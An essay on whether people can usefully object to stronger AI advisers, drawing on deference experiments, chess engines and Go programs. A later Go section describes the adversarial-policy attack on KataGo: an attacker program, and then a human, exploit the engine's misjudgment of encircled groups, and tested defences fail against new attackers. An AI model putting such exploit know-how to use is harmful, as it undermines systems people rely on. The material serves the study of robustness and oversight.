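Biswas and colleagues stress that people who report the same opinion as before may still have changed their minds. Someone may shift slightly and not bother to move the slider, or may give only round numbers. If the pattern is real, though, an engineer could lose several arguments without any visible effect and then become much less willing to object after the next one. A manager looking at the average for twenty engineers would see a gentle decline and might miss the few who had stopped objecting.

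### Disagreeing less over time

People can also stop objecting because their first opinions change. The Journal of Management Studies' *The Confidence Equation* summarises six studies in which people rated companies' credit over three sessions and 30 rounds. In each round they made an estimate, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their own. They also received feedback on their accuracy and the AI's.

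As participants gained experience, the estimates they made before seeing the AI's advice on a case moved closer to the AI's own. They also relied more on the advice, and their accuracy improved. But they never deferred completely, and most final answers lay between the person's first estimate and the AI's. Full-time employees behaved much like the other participants.

Some participants also saw the company's credit score from the previous year. They were much more likely to follow the AI when that score was close to its estimate, and fell back on their own intuition when the two conflicted. An engineer might also accept a surprising order more readily if last year's inspection report supported it, which is sensible as long as the system did not just copy its answer from that report.

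The change in first estimates makes a falling number of objections even harder to interpret. If the participants learned from the AI what makes a company risky, they became better judges and had fewer reasons to object. But they may also have picked up its blind spots. An engineer who learns to read turbines from the system's orders could carefully form her own view every day and still miss the same faults the system misses. She would still use her veto, but she would catch fewer and fewer of the system's mistakes.

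Researchers could find out which had happened by giving people cases the AI gets wrong and asking for their opinion before they see its advice. If experienced users make the AI's mistakes more often than beginners do, they have learned its errors along with its knowledge.

### What rejected advice does to confidence

Most of the evidence so far is about people who give way, but rejecting advice may also weaken a person's next objection. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, published that August. After a short conversation with another player, participants decided how much money to give that player. They then predicted how much the other player had given them and rated their confidence. The researchers next showed them an estimate labelled as coming from an AI,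 deliberately set above or below their prediction, and asked for a final prediction and a new confidence rating.

People were less confident in their answers after the advice, and confidence fell more among those who rejected the advice and kept their own answers. If that doubt lasts, an engineer who vetoes an order for one turbine in the morning might be slower to veto another order that afternoon, even though nobody has yet inspected the turbine to see whether the first veto was right.

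That would be a second route to losing a veto, and it would need no feedback. It is compatible with what Lu and Yin found, because a disagreement could lower a person's confidence in both the adviser and herself. But the evidence for this route is weak. Every group in the experiment received advice, so some of the fall in confidence might have happened without it. People who rejected the advice may have started out more confident, which would have given them further to fall, and unusually high ratings tend to drop when people give a second rating. Salvador also notes that the study does not show how long the drop lasts.

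Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of the less confident moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of the more confident. The difference was smaller when confidence and accuracy were poorly matched. So showing people which of their confident judgements have been right may help more than making them feel surer of themselves. Before the system arrived, the engineer had seldom needed to check which of those judgements were right.

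### A longer test

None of the studies described here gave people hundreds of real disagreements with an adviser far better than they were. Jones and colleagues gave each person three disagreements in one session, with no reward for accuracy. They acknowledge that months or years of use could have substantially different effects. The credit-rating studies were longer, but had only 30 rounds, many of which may have involved no serious disagreement. Li and Steyvers ran 50 rounds with an AI that was right half the time.

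The missing experiment would take a lot of work. At the accuracies assumed earlier, 95% for the system and 70% for the engineer, a participant would need to judge about 940 cases to disagree with the system 300 times, and she would be right in only about 33 of those disagreements. To learn whether the veto weakens, researchers would have to check whether she defends her correct objections less often in the last hundred disagreements than in the first.

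With an adviser that is right 99% of the time, the person it advises would be right in only about 7 of 300 disagreements. To study enough of those cases, researchers would have to plant extra mistakes, which would worsen the adviser's record, or follow a very large number of people. The nearest substitute is the experience of chess and Go players, who have practiced for years with engines much stronger than themselves, although nobody randomly assigned them to do so.

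## Chess: whether a weaker player's objection is still worth hearing

Chess players have had decades to get used to machines that play better than they do. In the 1990s a strong player could still correct an engine's judgement of some positions. Today leading players say they can't. This change shows that a person's objection to a stronger adviser is useful while the person can still correct some of its judgements, but that after that point it may only be a habit formed when the machines were weaker.

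### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's chess computer Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. In the rematch in New York in May 1997, he won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the sixth, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½. As its opponent, he had no veto over its moves, but he had to decide, much as an overseer does, whether a move that looked wrong was a mistake or something he hadn't understood.

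According to a popular story, Kasparov misjudged Deep Blue from the start. Near the end of game 1, in a losing position, Deep Blue made an odd rook move, its 44th. The move puzzled Kasparov, and he attributed it to "superior intelligence", according to *Man vs Machine*, a history of the matches on his website. The move allegedly came from a bug, in which the program could not choose a good move and fell back on a fail-safe. The statistician Nate Silver has proposed that Kasparov took the move as a sign of deeper intelligence, and that this led him to lose game 2.

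The record of the game confirms the move and shows that it didn't help, since Deep Blue resigned after Kasparov's next move. But the bug is hearsay in this account, and its effect on game 2 is Silver's interpretation. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a 1997 report on the match by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat, describes game 1 without mentioning the 44th move. They recall that Kasparov was exuberant afterwards, and they thought the machine had played exactly as he expected. He may have hidden his worries, but nothing in their report suggests that he left the board in awe.

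Kasparov was rightly impressed by Game 2. On its 37th move, Deep Blue passed up a queen move that won material and played a quiet bishop move instead. Kasparov said that only the best players in the world could have found it. The programmers explained that Deep Blue had spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of the usual three, and had calculated that the queen move would give Kasparov too much in return. A week after the match, Kasparov wrote that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger", and that the game had left a scar that spoiled his concentration in the games that followed.

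Eight moves after the bishop move, Kasparov resigned. Chess players on the internet soon found that he could have forced a draw by giving check again and again. His team waited until lunch the next day to tell him, and he thought for five minutes before he agreed. Hartston (1997), in *Chess*, a newspaper column from that week, gives the drawing line and reports that IBM's team had put its first move to Deep Blue. After several minutes, the machine also judged the game a draw. (Later writers are more cautious. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls the position "possibly drawn".)

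His reason for resigning is less certain. Schaeffer and Plaat think he hadn't seen the draw and, having been losing all game, expected defeat and wanted to cut short the humiliation. He may also have assumed that a machine capable of the bishop move would not have left him a way out. That fits his complaint after game 3, when he said he could not understand how a computer that found such a move had missed an "easy" draw, and suggested that a person had been helping it.

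The programmers understood why this happened. Deep Blue could search far enough ahead to find the reasons for the bishop move, but the draw lay slightly beyond its search. The same method therefore produced a brilliant move and a serious mistake within a few minutes of play. A person who can find such a move can usually avoid such a mistake, and Kasparov judged the machine as he would have judged a grandmaster.

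Once someone believes that a machine calculates further ahead than they do, they can mistake its errors for insight, because both look like moves they can't explain. Kasparov also risked only some time and pride by playing on, while resigning guaranteed a loss, so even a small chance that Deep Blue had made a mistake was a reason to keep looking.

In game 6 Kasparov may have made the opposite mistake. He allowed a knight sacrifice in the opening and lost in 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two moves in the wrong order. Kasparov later said, in an explanation quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, that he knew the sacrifice was strong but didn't expect a machine to give up a piece without a concrete gain in sight. Deep Blue played it at once, and he concluded that IBM's team had already entered the move in its opening library. If his account is right, he lost because he underestimated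 the machine, a week after its bishop move in game 2 had stunned him.

### When people could still correct the engine

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, but it judged them by rules that its programmers had written with the help of chess masters. In *When machines take over*, the sociologist Anicker (2025) explains that masters often know a pawn structure is bad without being able to say why, so programmers could not turn that knowledge into rules. Such engines were superb in chaotic positions but weak in quiet ones that called for a long-term plan. In game 1, Kasparov had sacrificed material to reach a position that computers were known to misjudge.

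After his defeat, Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine during the game. Freestyle chess allowed any combination of people and computers on a team. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three computers to win an online freestyle tournament, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov attributed the amateurs' win to their skill in getting the programs to look deeply into the right positions.

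Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared results from ordinary chess tournaments, tournaments for people working with engines, and tournaments between engines. The skills that helped people work with engines were unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess ability. Strong players may have trusted their own judgement too much, like the professional forecasters who took less of an algorithm's advice than lay people did. Either way, the best player was not automatically the best person to hold the veto, and knowing where the engine went wrong was at least as useful as playing well.

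Some invented numbers show how such knowledge could help, and how it could stop helping. Suppose that 150 positions in every 1,000 are quiet, and that the engine chooses the right move in 100 of them and the player in 120. She is a worse player overall, but if she decides the quiet positions herself and follows the engine everywhere else, the team gets 20 more moves right than the engine would alone. Like the leaking oil in the engineer's case, a quiet position is a sign that her objection is worth trusting. Suppose a new engine is then right in 148 of the 150. If she keeps to her rule, the team gets 28 fewer moves right than the new engine would alone, even though her skill hasn't changed and the rule had an excellent record with the old engine.

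In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without any human rules for judging positions. Two years later Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on the same design, overtook the best rule-based engines while examining far fewer positions. It was especially good at the strategic judgement that people had been supplying. It also pushed pawns forward at the edge of the board, which players had traditionally been taught was slow and weakening, and grandmasters adopted the idea almost immediately.

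Anicker collected 271 hours of commentary on leading tournaments between 2013 and 2024, along with talks and interviews. In one talk, a grandmaster ranked in the world's top 20 said that engines "cannot be corrected anymore by human players". A former challenger for the world title recalled that ten years earlier they had been quite unafraid to use an ordinary laptop and human knowledge against a supercomputer. By 2024 they suspected that a supercomputer might do better alone.

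These are opinions, but the ratings support them. The highest rating any person has reached is 2,882, by Magnus Carlsen, and in April 2025 the engine Stockfish stood at an estimated 3,642. If d is the difference between two ratings, the standard formula for the weaker side's expected score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400)).

A 760-point rating difference gives the weaker player an expected score of about 0.012 per game, equivalent to one draw and 39 losses in 40 games. This figure is rough because the two ratings come from separate pools of opponents. It also describes whole games, and a player who would lose almost all of them could still be right about an occasional move, though she would have to know which one for her objection to be useful.

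People still try to find such moves in correspondence chess. Each side has days to think, and the international federation allows engines, so a serious game is now one person with engines against another. Players still choose the openings, decide which variations deserve hours of computer time and steer towards positions that are hard for engines to resolve. Most games between the leading players end in draws, which suggests that a person seldom finds a winning idea that the opponent's engine cannot answer. The draws don't prove that the players' choices are worthless, since both sides have a person making them. A match between such a player and the same engines running unattended would better test whether the person adds anything.

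An objection can still be useful as a suggestion for the machine to check. Deep Blue missed Kasparov's draw during the game but found it within minutes once somebody entered the first move, because a search that begins one move later reaches further into the game. When checking is that quick, a player who is willing to ask can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. Engines now search so deeply that such hints help less often, and whatever made an engine miss a good move may also stop it from recognising the move when a player suggests it.

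Chess commentators now rarely press an objection to an engine's evaluation. In 2013 the world championship commentators worked without engines, while viewers could see the commentators' mistakes on their own computers. From 2014 broadcasts added a bar that shows which side the engine rates as better, and by how much, but not the moves it recommends. Anicker finds that commentators start from the bar and quickly withdraw or soften an opinion when the bar moves against them.

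Players also measure themselves by "accuracy", which now means how closely their moves match the engine's. This is a sensible measure for nearly everyone, but it counts every disagreement as the player's mistake. If a grandmaster found a better move than the engine did, the score would count it as an error, at least until a newer engine changed the evaluation. A record of disagreements kept this way could not show that the adviser was ever wrong.

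### Good advice that a person cannot follow

A player can have a sound reason to reject the engine's move even if it is the best one on the board. The engine rates the move as if the player will play the rest of the game as well as the engine would. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues argue that advice should allow for the mistakes a person is likely to make afterwards.

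Suppose that a sacrifice would win 90% of games if an engine played the remaining moves, but only 35% if the player did. A simpler move would win 70% with an engine's follow-up and 55% with hers. An ordinary engine recommends the sacrifice. If she will get no more help, she should play the simpler move. Narayanan and colleagues write the relevant quantity as

Qᴴ(s, a) = the expected result if she plays move a in position s and then continues in her own way.

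If an adviser may step in only once, the best move to suggest is the one with the highest Qᴴ. If it may step in several times, one proposal is to prioritize moments when the player's likely move has a much lower Qᴴ than the best move.

Grandmasters prepare openings by memorising long sequences of engine moves, and they often make mistakes once an opponent departs from them, because they never understood why the moves were good. A commentator at the 2024 world championship called this disconnect "terrible", and said that a player's computer assistant is "far, far too strong for you". Some players choose second-best moves early on to get the opponent away from memorised lines. They do this without disputing the engine's analysis, because its evaluation doesn't take into account that the opponent is a person.

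The engineer at the wind farm might likewise accept that the system has found the best repair but still reject it because no crew within reach can carry it out. She is relying on knowledge the system may not have, so her having lost arguments about bearings is little reason to dismiss her objection. She may not always have this advantage, though. Narayanan and colleagues use models trained on large numbers of online games to predict how people will play, and an adviser with a good enough model of her crews could also take their limits into account.

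### Showing the move or only the moment

An adviser can also point out that a decision is critical without recommending what to do. Poulidis, Ge, H. Bastani and O. Bastani tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, ranging from amateurs to elite professionals and including 36 with master titles. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* gives the researchers' own account. Each player completed full games under three conditions. In some games, an AI showed the best move at certain critical moments, which the researchers call an action signal. In others, it only marked the moment as critical, which they call an attention signal. In the rest, the players had no help.

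Seeing the best move improved play at that moment more than a warning that the position contained something important. But players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the unaided moves that followed, which the researchers call the "uncharted waters" effect. After a warning, players thought harder, chose better moves than they would have without it and played better afterwards. For expert players, warnings produced over 70% of the benefit of being shown the move. Less experienced players gained less from warnings, presumably because a warning doesn't help much if you can't find what is important in the position.

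Participants did better with either kind of help than with none, so the later mistakes did not cancel the gain from good moves. The researchers attribute the mistakes to reduced effort, and one participant admitted, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

Narayanan and colleagues' argument suggests another explanation. An engine's move can lead to a position that the player would never have chosen and doesn't know how to handle, whereas a player who only receives a warning reaches a position she chose herself. Cases in which the AI showed a move the player was about to make anyway could help distinguish the two explanations. Her next moves should still suffer if lost effort is the cause, but not if the unfamiliar position is.

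The experiment did not test anyone's veto, because the advice was highly accurate and players had little reason to reject it. But a player who follows a signal without calculating would have no way to notice a wrong one. An attention signal includes no recommended move to defer to, so she has to form her own view. A wind farm's system could similarly flag a turbine for the engineer to examine without recommending what to do with it. She would then be using the skill that her veto depends on, though she might never look at a turbine that the system failed to flag.

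A longer study by some of the same researchers tracked how chess skill itself changed. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, describes the participants as 216 chess club members, about half 18 or younger, who trained at home for 12 weeks. Everyone played against an engine set to their level and received automatic tips at critical positions. According to the study's *Research platform overview*, one group could also ask the program to reveal the move.

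Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that students who could ask for help improved by 30%, while those who got only automatic help improved by 64%. The students who could ask knew they were relying on the help too much, but INSEAD Knowledge notes that they used it more as the weeks went by. So warning the engineer that she is losing her judgement may not be enough. However, these were learners, and relying on AI might weaken an expert's existing skill more slowly than it holds back a student's learning.

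### A partner of unknown strength

Players in these experiments had good reason to think the engine was better than they were. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) instead studied players who had to work out their partner's strength for themselves. They used hand-and-brain chess, in which one partner (the "brain") names a type of piece and the other (the "hand") chooses a move with it. They paired 21 chess club members, rated from 400 (a novice) to 2,200 (a strong club player), with an AI and let them choose a role on every turn. The AI was Maia, an engine trained to imitate human moves, including mistakes. The researchers set it to a rating of 1,500 without telling the players.

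Several players assumed at first that the AI was better than they were. One changed their mind after an early move lost a knight, and from then on usually chose the role that gave the AI fewer ways to go wrong. Another grew more confident in the AI as the game went on, because its decisions kept matching the player's own intentions. Two suspected that it was playing badly on purpose, since its good moves showed that it could do better. Kasparov reasoned similarly in 1997, when he suspected human intervention because the machine's best and worst moves seemed inconsistent with each other.

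Some players were more willing to trust the odd moves. One wondered whether there was "some deeper reasoning I didn't think about", and another kept relying on the AI because it might see further ahead. Yang's *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* reports the same reaction in an earlier version of the study with eight players. This was a fair guess for a novice to make about a partner rated 1,500, but it would usually have been wrong for the strongest players. A few players tested the AI by giving it an easy decision, such as whether to rescue a piece under attack. This test can identify a very weak partner, but passing it is little evidence that the AI's strangest moves have deeper reasoning behind them.

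The evidence that confidence rose and fell comes mainly from interviews after the game, when players already knew the result. Their average trust in the AI was 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. Winners averaged 3.4 and the others 2.4, but the group was so small that the difference could be due to chance.

The moves recorded during play give little reason to think that the players divided the work well. By Stockfish's evaluation, the team's next move lost an average of 0.79 pawns after a player changed roles, compared with 0.60 when the player kept the same role. Changing roles may have caused some of the difference, since players had to think about their partner as well as the board. They may also have switched when they were already confused. With 21 players, the difference in complexity before a switch was small enough to be chance, though the eight-player version had suggested that people switch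 more in complex positions.

### How far the chess evidence reaches

Learning when to defer is unusually easy in chess. A game ends within hours, the result is beyond dispute, and players can replay a doubtful position against the engine as often as they like. The engineer may wait a year to learn whether a bearing was sound, and if she stops the turbine, she may never find out what would have happened.

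Tournament players also keep practising without help, because the rules forbid engines during play. That may be why decades of stronger machines have not ruined human chess. Players now become grandmasters younger than they used to, and Gukesh Dommaraju won the world championship in 2024 at 18. Critics of automation can point out that no such rule applies at a wind farm, and that the students who could ask for moves at any time learned less than half as much.

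The goal of chess is fixed as well. Players may disagree about how much risk to take in a particular game, but nobody has to settle what counts as checkmate. When the decision is whether to close an ageing wind farm, the people affected may want different things, and an adviser's skill at predicting bearing failures doesn't tell them whose wishes should come first. Anicker adds that people watch chess because they care about the players. They accept worse moves in order to watch humans compete, but patients would not accept worse diagnoses in order to have a human radiologist.

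An engine also has no interests of its own, so researchers who study dishonest advice in chess have to design advisers that give it. A player who consults an engine only has to ask whether it is right. Playing 40 games against Stockfish would therefore not prepare her to judge whose interests the advice serves when a system's owner profits from her decision.

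## Go: what professionals did with moves that looked wrong

Chess engines overtook people slowly enough for strong players to learn where the machines were weak. In Go the change took about two years. At the start of 2015 no program could beat a professional without a head start of several stones. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1, and in 2017 a stronger version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0. By then professionals could run similar programs at home, and the programs' moves contradicted much of what the players had been taught. Databases hold the moves of tens of thousands of professional games, so researchers can check how the players responded.

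Two players fight for territory, as DW's *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* (2016) puts it, by taking turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Nobody can calculate more than a small fraction of the possible continuations, so players also rely on maxims about where stones belong. One maxim is that early in the game, stones usually go on the third line from the edge, which secures territory, or the fourth, which gives influence over the centre. Pressing down on an opponent from the fifth line normally gives away too much territory along the side.

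### Move 37

AlphaGo played move 37 of game 2 on the fifth line, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, called it a very strange move in the English commentary. His co-commentator, Chris Garlock, thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to answer. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, said he had never seen a person play such a move, and soon called it beautiful.

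Griffin (2026) recounts in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* that DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from 30 million moves and then from millions of games against itself. It could therefore estimate how likely a person was to choose any given move, and it put the chance of move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. Its search, which looked ahead from each candidate move, favoured move 37 anyway.

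Lee resigned after 211 moves. He later said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities until move 37 convinced him that it was creative. Ten years later, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, still presents that move as the one that demonstrated the potential of AI (*From games to biology and beyond*, 2026).

AlphaGo's 37th move is an unusually clear example of a counterintuitive correct answer. Experts publicly doubted it before anyone knew how the game would end, and AlphaGo won within hours. But the win is weaker evidence for the move than it seems. AlphaGo made about a hundred moves in that game and won four of the match's five games, so it would probably have won this one with a conventional 37th move too. To judge the move itself, players had to work out what it accomplished or analyze it with another engine.

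Lee drew a wider lesson from the match. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) quotes him as wondering whether the moves he had known were the right ones and concluding that he had to study more. The engineer drew the same lesson from the cracked bearing, at least about her confidence. When Lee retired in 2019, he said he felt helpless against AI programs and didn't think he could beat them (The Korea Times, 2021).

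### Lee's move 78

Three days after move 37, Lee won game 4. He was behind when he played move 78, a wedge between two black stones in the centre, which the Chinese professional Gu Li called a divine move. AlphaGo had put the chance of a person playing it at about 1 in 10,000, as it had for move 37, and had barely prepared for it. Its reply, move 79, was a mistake, but Hassabis reported during the game that AlphaGo still estimated its winning chances at about 70% at that point and that the estimate fell sharply only at move 87.

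A run of very bad moves followed. David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, described moves 87 to 101 as typical mistakes of programs that search by random sampling. Such a program chooses moves to maximise its chance of winning, however small the margin of victory. When nearly every continuation loses, it may choose a move that works only if the opponent overlooks an obvious reply, and each time the opponent replies correctly, the program's position gets a little worse.

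So at least some commentators recognised that these moves were bad, whereas Kasparov in 1997 had apparently credited a machine with foresight it lacked. The commentators had seen weaker Go programs collapse in the same way, so they had reason to call the moves bad without having to calculate better than AlphaGo.

DeepMind's staff had another clue because they could see the program's estimate of its chances of winning, which collapsed just before the worst moves. But the estimate had stayed too high from move 79 to move 86, so anyone who trusted strange moves whenever the estimate was high would have been misled during those moves.

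AlphaGo also made a bad mistake early in game 5, when it missed a tactic that strong players know, though it recovered and won. The match produced one celebrated strange move, move 37, and a good many poor ones that people have mostly forgotten. Someone who judges from famous examples will therefore overestimate how often a surprising answer proves right. A disagreement record should include the surprises that failed.

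### Better openings, and fewer of them

Shin and colleagues measured what happened to professional play as a whole. They took more than 5.8 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021 and had KataGo, a free engine much stronger than any person, evaluate each one. For every move, KataGo estimated the chance of winning after its own preferred move and after the move actually played. The quality score is

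100% − (win rate after the engine's move − win rate after the player's move).

A player who gives up 3 percentage points scores 97%. The researchers looked at only the first 60 moves of each game, where earlier work had suggested people learned most from engines.

The quality of professionals' moves hardly changed for 66 years and then rose steeply after 2016. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before, and found that these new moves began to come earlier. Before strong engines, a new move was on average 0.61 points worse than a familiar one, controlling for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09 points, because familiar moves had improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11.

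The study has no comparison group of professionals without engines, but a sudden improvement after six flat decades is hard to explain without engines. Shin and colleagues add that Choi, Kang and two co-authors confirmed the improvement in a 2022 paper. A harder problem is that an engine grades the moves, as with accuracy scores in chess, so this method could never reveal an error that players had learned from engines. Still, KataGo is so much stronger than people that most of the improvement must be real.

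Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, then looked at which openings professionals play, using about 15 million moves from 69,996 games between 2003 and 2021. They studied joseki, the sequences that open play in a corner, and defined each as the first eight alternating moves there. Players had refined joseki over centuries to give both sides a fair result. The researchers compared games before and after February 2017, when the public could first download Leela, a strong engine.

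| | Before engines | After engines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most popular post-engine sequence | almost 0% | up to 18.7% |
| Combined share of the four most popular sequences | about 8–13% | up to 37% |
| Concentration index | about 0.005 | about 0.05 |

Players quickly abandoned their old favourite sequences. Engines rated the new ones as fairer to both sides, so the change was an advance in knowledge. But players also concentrated on a few of them. This can be measured by the number of equally popular sequences that would produce the observed concentration, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of all the sequences. That number fell from about 200 to about 20.

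Shin and colleagues found more novelty, and Choi and colleagues found less variety. These results are compatible because the sequences that took over after 2017 were new to professional play, and because a game can combine familiar corners into a whole-board position that nobody has seen before. It is less clear how much variety Go lost overall, since players may have become more inventive later in the game. Choi and colleagues did find that players now spend less time on the standard sequences and more on the later stages, which they can't prepare with an engine.

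The best professionals converged most on the same opening sequences. In 2021 the ten most popular sequences made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of players and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that engines show which move is better but not why, and that the best players are better able to work out the reason. That is plausible, but the best players may just spend more hours memorising. Either way, the players best qualified to object to an engine's opening moves are now the ones who agree with them most often. If the engine is wrong about one of the popular sequences, most of these players are probably wrong about it too, so few will object.

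### Learning a reason or copying a move

Michelle Kim's *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think*, published in MIT Technology Review in February 2026, reports that professionals train by trying to reproduce the engine's moves as closely as possible, even when they don't understand why it chose them. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, picks the engine's move more than 37% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. Lee told MIT Technology Review that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art", as quoted by smatovic (2026) in the forum thread *Article*.

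For the veto, whether players would notice a bad recommendation matters more than whether Go is still an art. A player who has learned the reason for a move can tell when that reason no longer applies, but a player who has only copied the move will keep playing it. The two may make the same moves for years and get the same scores on a test like Shin and colleagues'.

Shin and colleagues tried to separate copying the engine from improvement in players' own decisions. About 40% of the human moves in their data matched KataGo's choice. With those excluded, the remaining moves still improved after 2016. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, though by move 21 about 99% of games have reached a position that is new to the database. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's line improved too. The rise in novelty barely changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from engine-against-engine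 games to the historical record, which made a novelty copied from an engine less likely to count as new.

These tests rule out the crudest kind of memorisation, in which a player recites the engine's first choice move by move. They are less good at ruling out the copying of smaller pieces, because a whole-board position can be new even when the player has memorised the corner in question. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice is also not necessarily original, since it may be KataGo's second choice or another program's first.

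Nuñez (2026), a Go teacher, argues in *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* that all of players' improvement comes before move 60, while they can still imitate memorised moves, and that later play, where games are decided, has not improved at all. Nuñez reasons that if players had understood the engine's moves, some of that understanding should have carried over to later play. One reader replied that the opening may just be where engines have produced the most usable knowledge. Advice about which corner to play first applies to every game, while advice about a fight at move 120 may never apply again. The lack of later improvement is therefore evidence against deep understanding, but it does not prove that players understand nothing.

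Players' own accounts of how they use engines are not much help. Nuñez taught at an online school whose practice league had no prizes or ratings, and estimates that about half the students consulted an engine during at least one game and a tenth did so habitually. Many had glanced at a second screen when stuck on a difficult move. In interviews they said they had stayed in control and were developing their own play. Nuñez also noticed that people who used an engine to check a suspicious game tended to decide that its moves were the natural ones anyway, and this anchoring also keeps disagreements out of the record.

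A better test would start with a position in which the engine recommends a surprising move, then change one distant stone so that the move no longer works. Only players who know why the move worked should change their answer. Researchers could also have the opponent answer a memorised sequence with a plausible mistake and see whether players can punish it. The most useful test of oversight would show players the engine's recommendation in positions it gets wrong, and researchers found a supply of such positions in 2022.

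### The encircled groups

Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported the discovery in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, by having it play a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly and rewarding it for winning. The second program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. It had found a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudges, but it was not good at Go in general.

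The attacker makes a small, safe group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. The ring is running out of adjacent empty points and lacks two eyes, so it is in danger of capture, but KataGo still rates it as safe and plays elsewhere. By the time its evaluation changes, KataGo can no longer save the ring, and it usually loses the game. One suggested explanation is that the network judges a group by passing information from each stone to its neighbours, and counts the same support more than once when the stones form a loop.

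People can use the trick without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur and one of the researchers, beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games, Choi Seung-woo reported in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* (2023). The news story's translated headline reverses the result. Pelrine built the outer circle slowly while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board. He said a human opponent would easily have noticed.

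KataGo had won an enormous number of games before this, and that record was accurate, but it contained almost no evidence about rings of this kind because ordinary opponents almost never make them. Suppose an engine has judged the safety of 100,000 groups without a mistake, and none was a ring. Its error rate for groups like those has an upper bound of about 3 in 100,000. For rings, the upper bound is still 100%, because the engine has never judged one. Ten faultless years at a wind farm could likewise provide no evidence about how its system handles heavy ice combined with a stuck sensor, if no winter had yet brought both.

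An average also depends on who chooses the cases. If dangerous rings turn up by chance in one game out of 100,000, the flaw barely affects an engine's win rate. Pelrine tried to build one in every game, and KataGo won one game out of 15. A low error rate therefore gives little protection against an opponent who has found the errors and can create the positions that cause them.

The flaw also casts doubt on the idea that a weaker judge with no special information should always defer. An amateur watching one of these games could have seen that the ring was about to die and confirmed it by counting a few moves ahead. After years of defeats by engines, though, the same amateur might well have assumed that KataGo had seen something deeper. It is sensible to check such an objection, and here checking takes a minute.

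Less encouragingly, people didn't discover the flaw by objecting. Professionals had been studying with strong engines for about five years, but it took a program that played more than a million games against KataGo to find a reliable way to exploit it. People then understood the trick and could use it themselves. This suggests that organisations need someone deliberately searching for rare faults, rather than relying only on the people who sign off recommendations to notice them.

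Developers have only partly fixed this weakness. KataGo's later versions trained on positions with rings and became more resistant to the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same encirclement. Readers discussing Nuñez's essay in 2026 similarly concluded that developers can block individual attacks but that others can still find new ones.

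### Shin Jin-seo's two stones

When Shin Jin-seo was 18, he lost to HanDol, a South Korean program. Aju News reported him saying that his generation of professionals would find it difficult to win even if they worked hard. In July 2026, as world number one, he beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* does not account for Pelrine's 14 wins, but Shin won an official match by playing sound Go, without the encirclement trick.

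The terms favoured him heavily. The *Yangcheng Evening News* (羊城晚报) reports in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that he began each game with two black stones already on the board, an advantage worth about 17 points. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while he was thinking.

Shin lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (*Seoul Shinmun* (서울신문), 2026) describes his strategy in the two wins as avoiding fights and concentrating on territory. Relative to Shin's 17-point head start, KataGo won back about 12.5 points in game 2 and 5.5 in game 3. These figures are rough, since a player who is comfortably ahead often gives up points for safety.

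The *Yangcheng Evening News* also describes how such a record affects a human opponent. When an engine starts a fight or leaves one of its own weak groups undefended, the human player is almost certain that it has an answer ready, which affects the player's nerve and choice of strategy. A human who left a weak group undefended would invite an attack, so the engine's reputation can protect it even when it has made a mistake. Shin reduced this problem by choosing quiet positions in which he seldom had to decide whether to trust the engine's moves.

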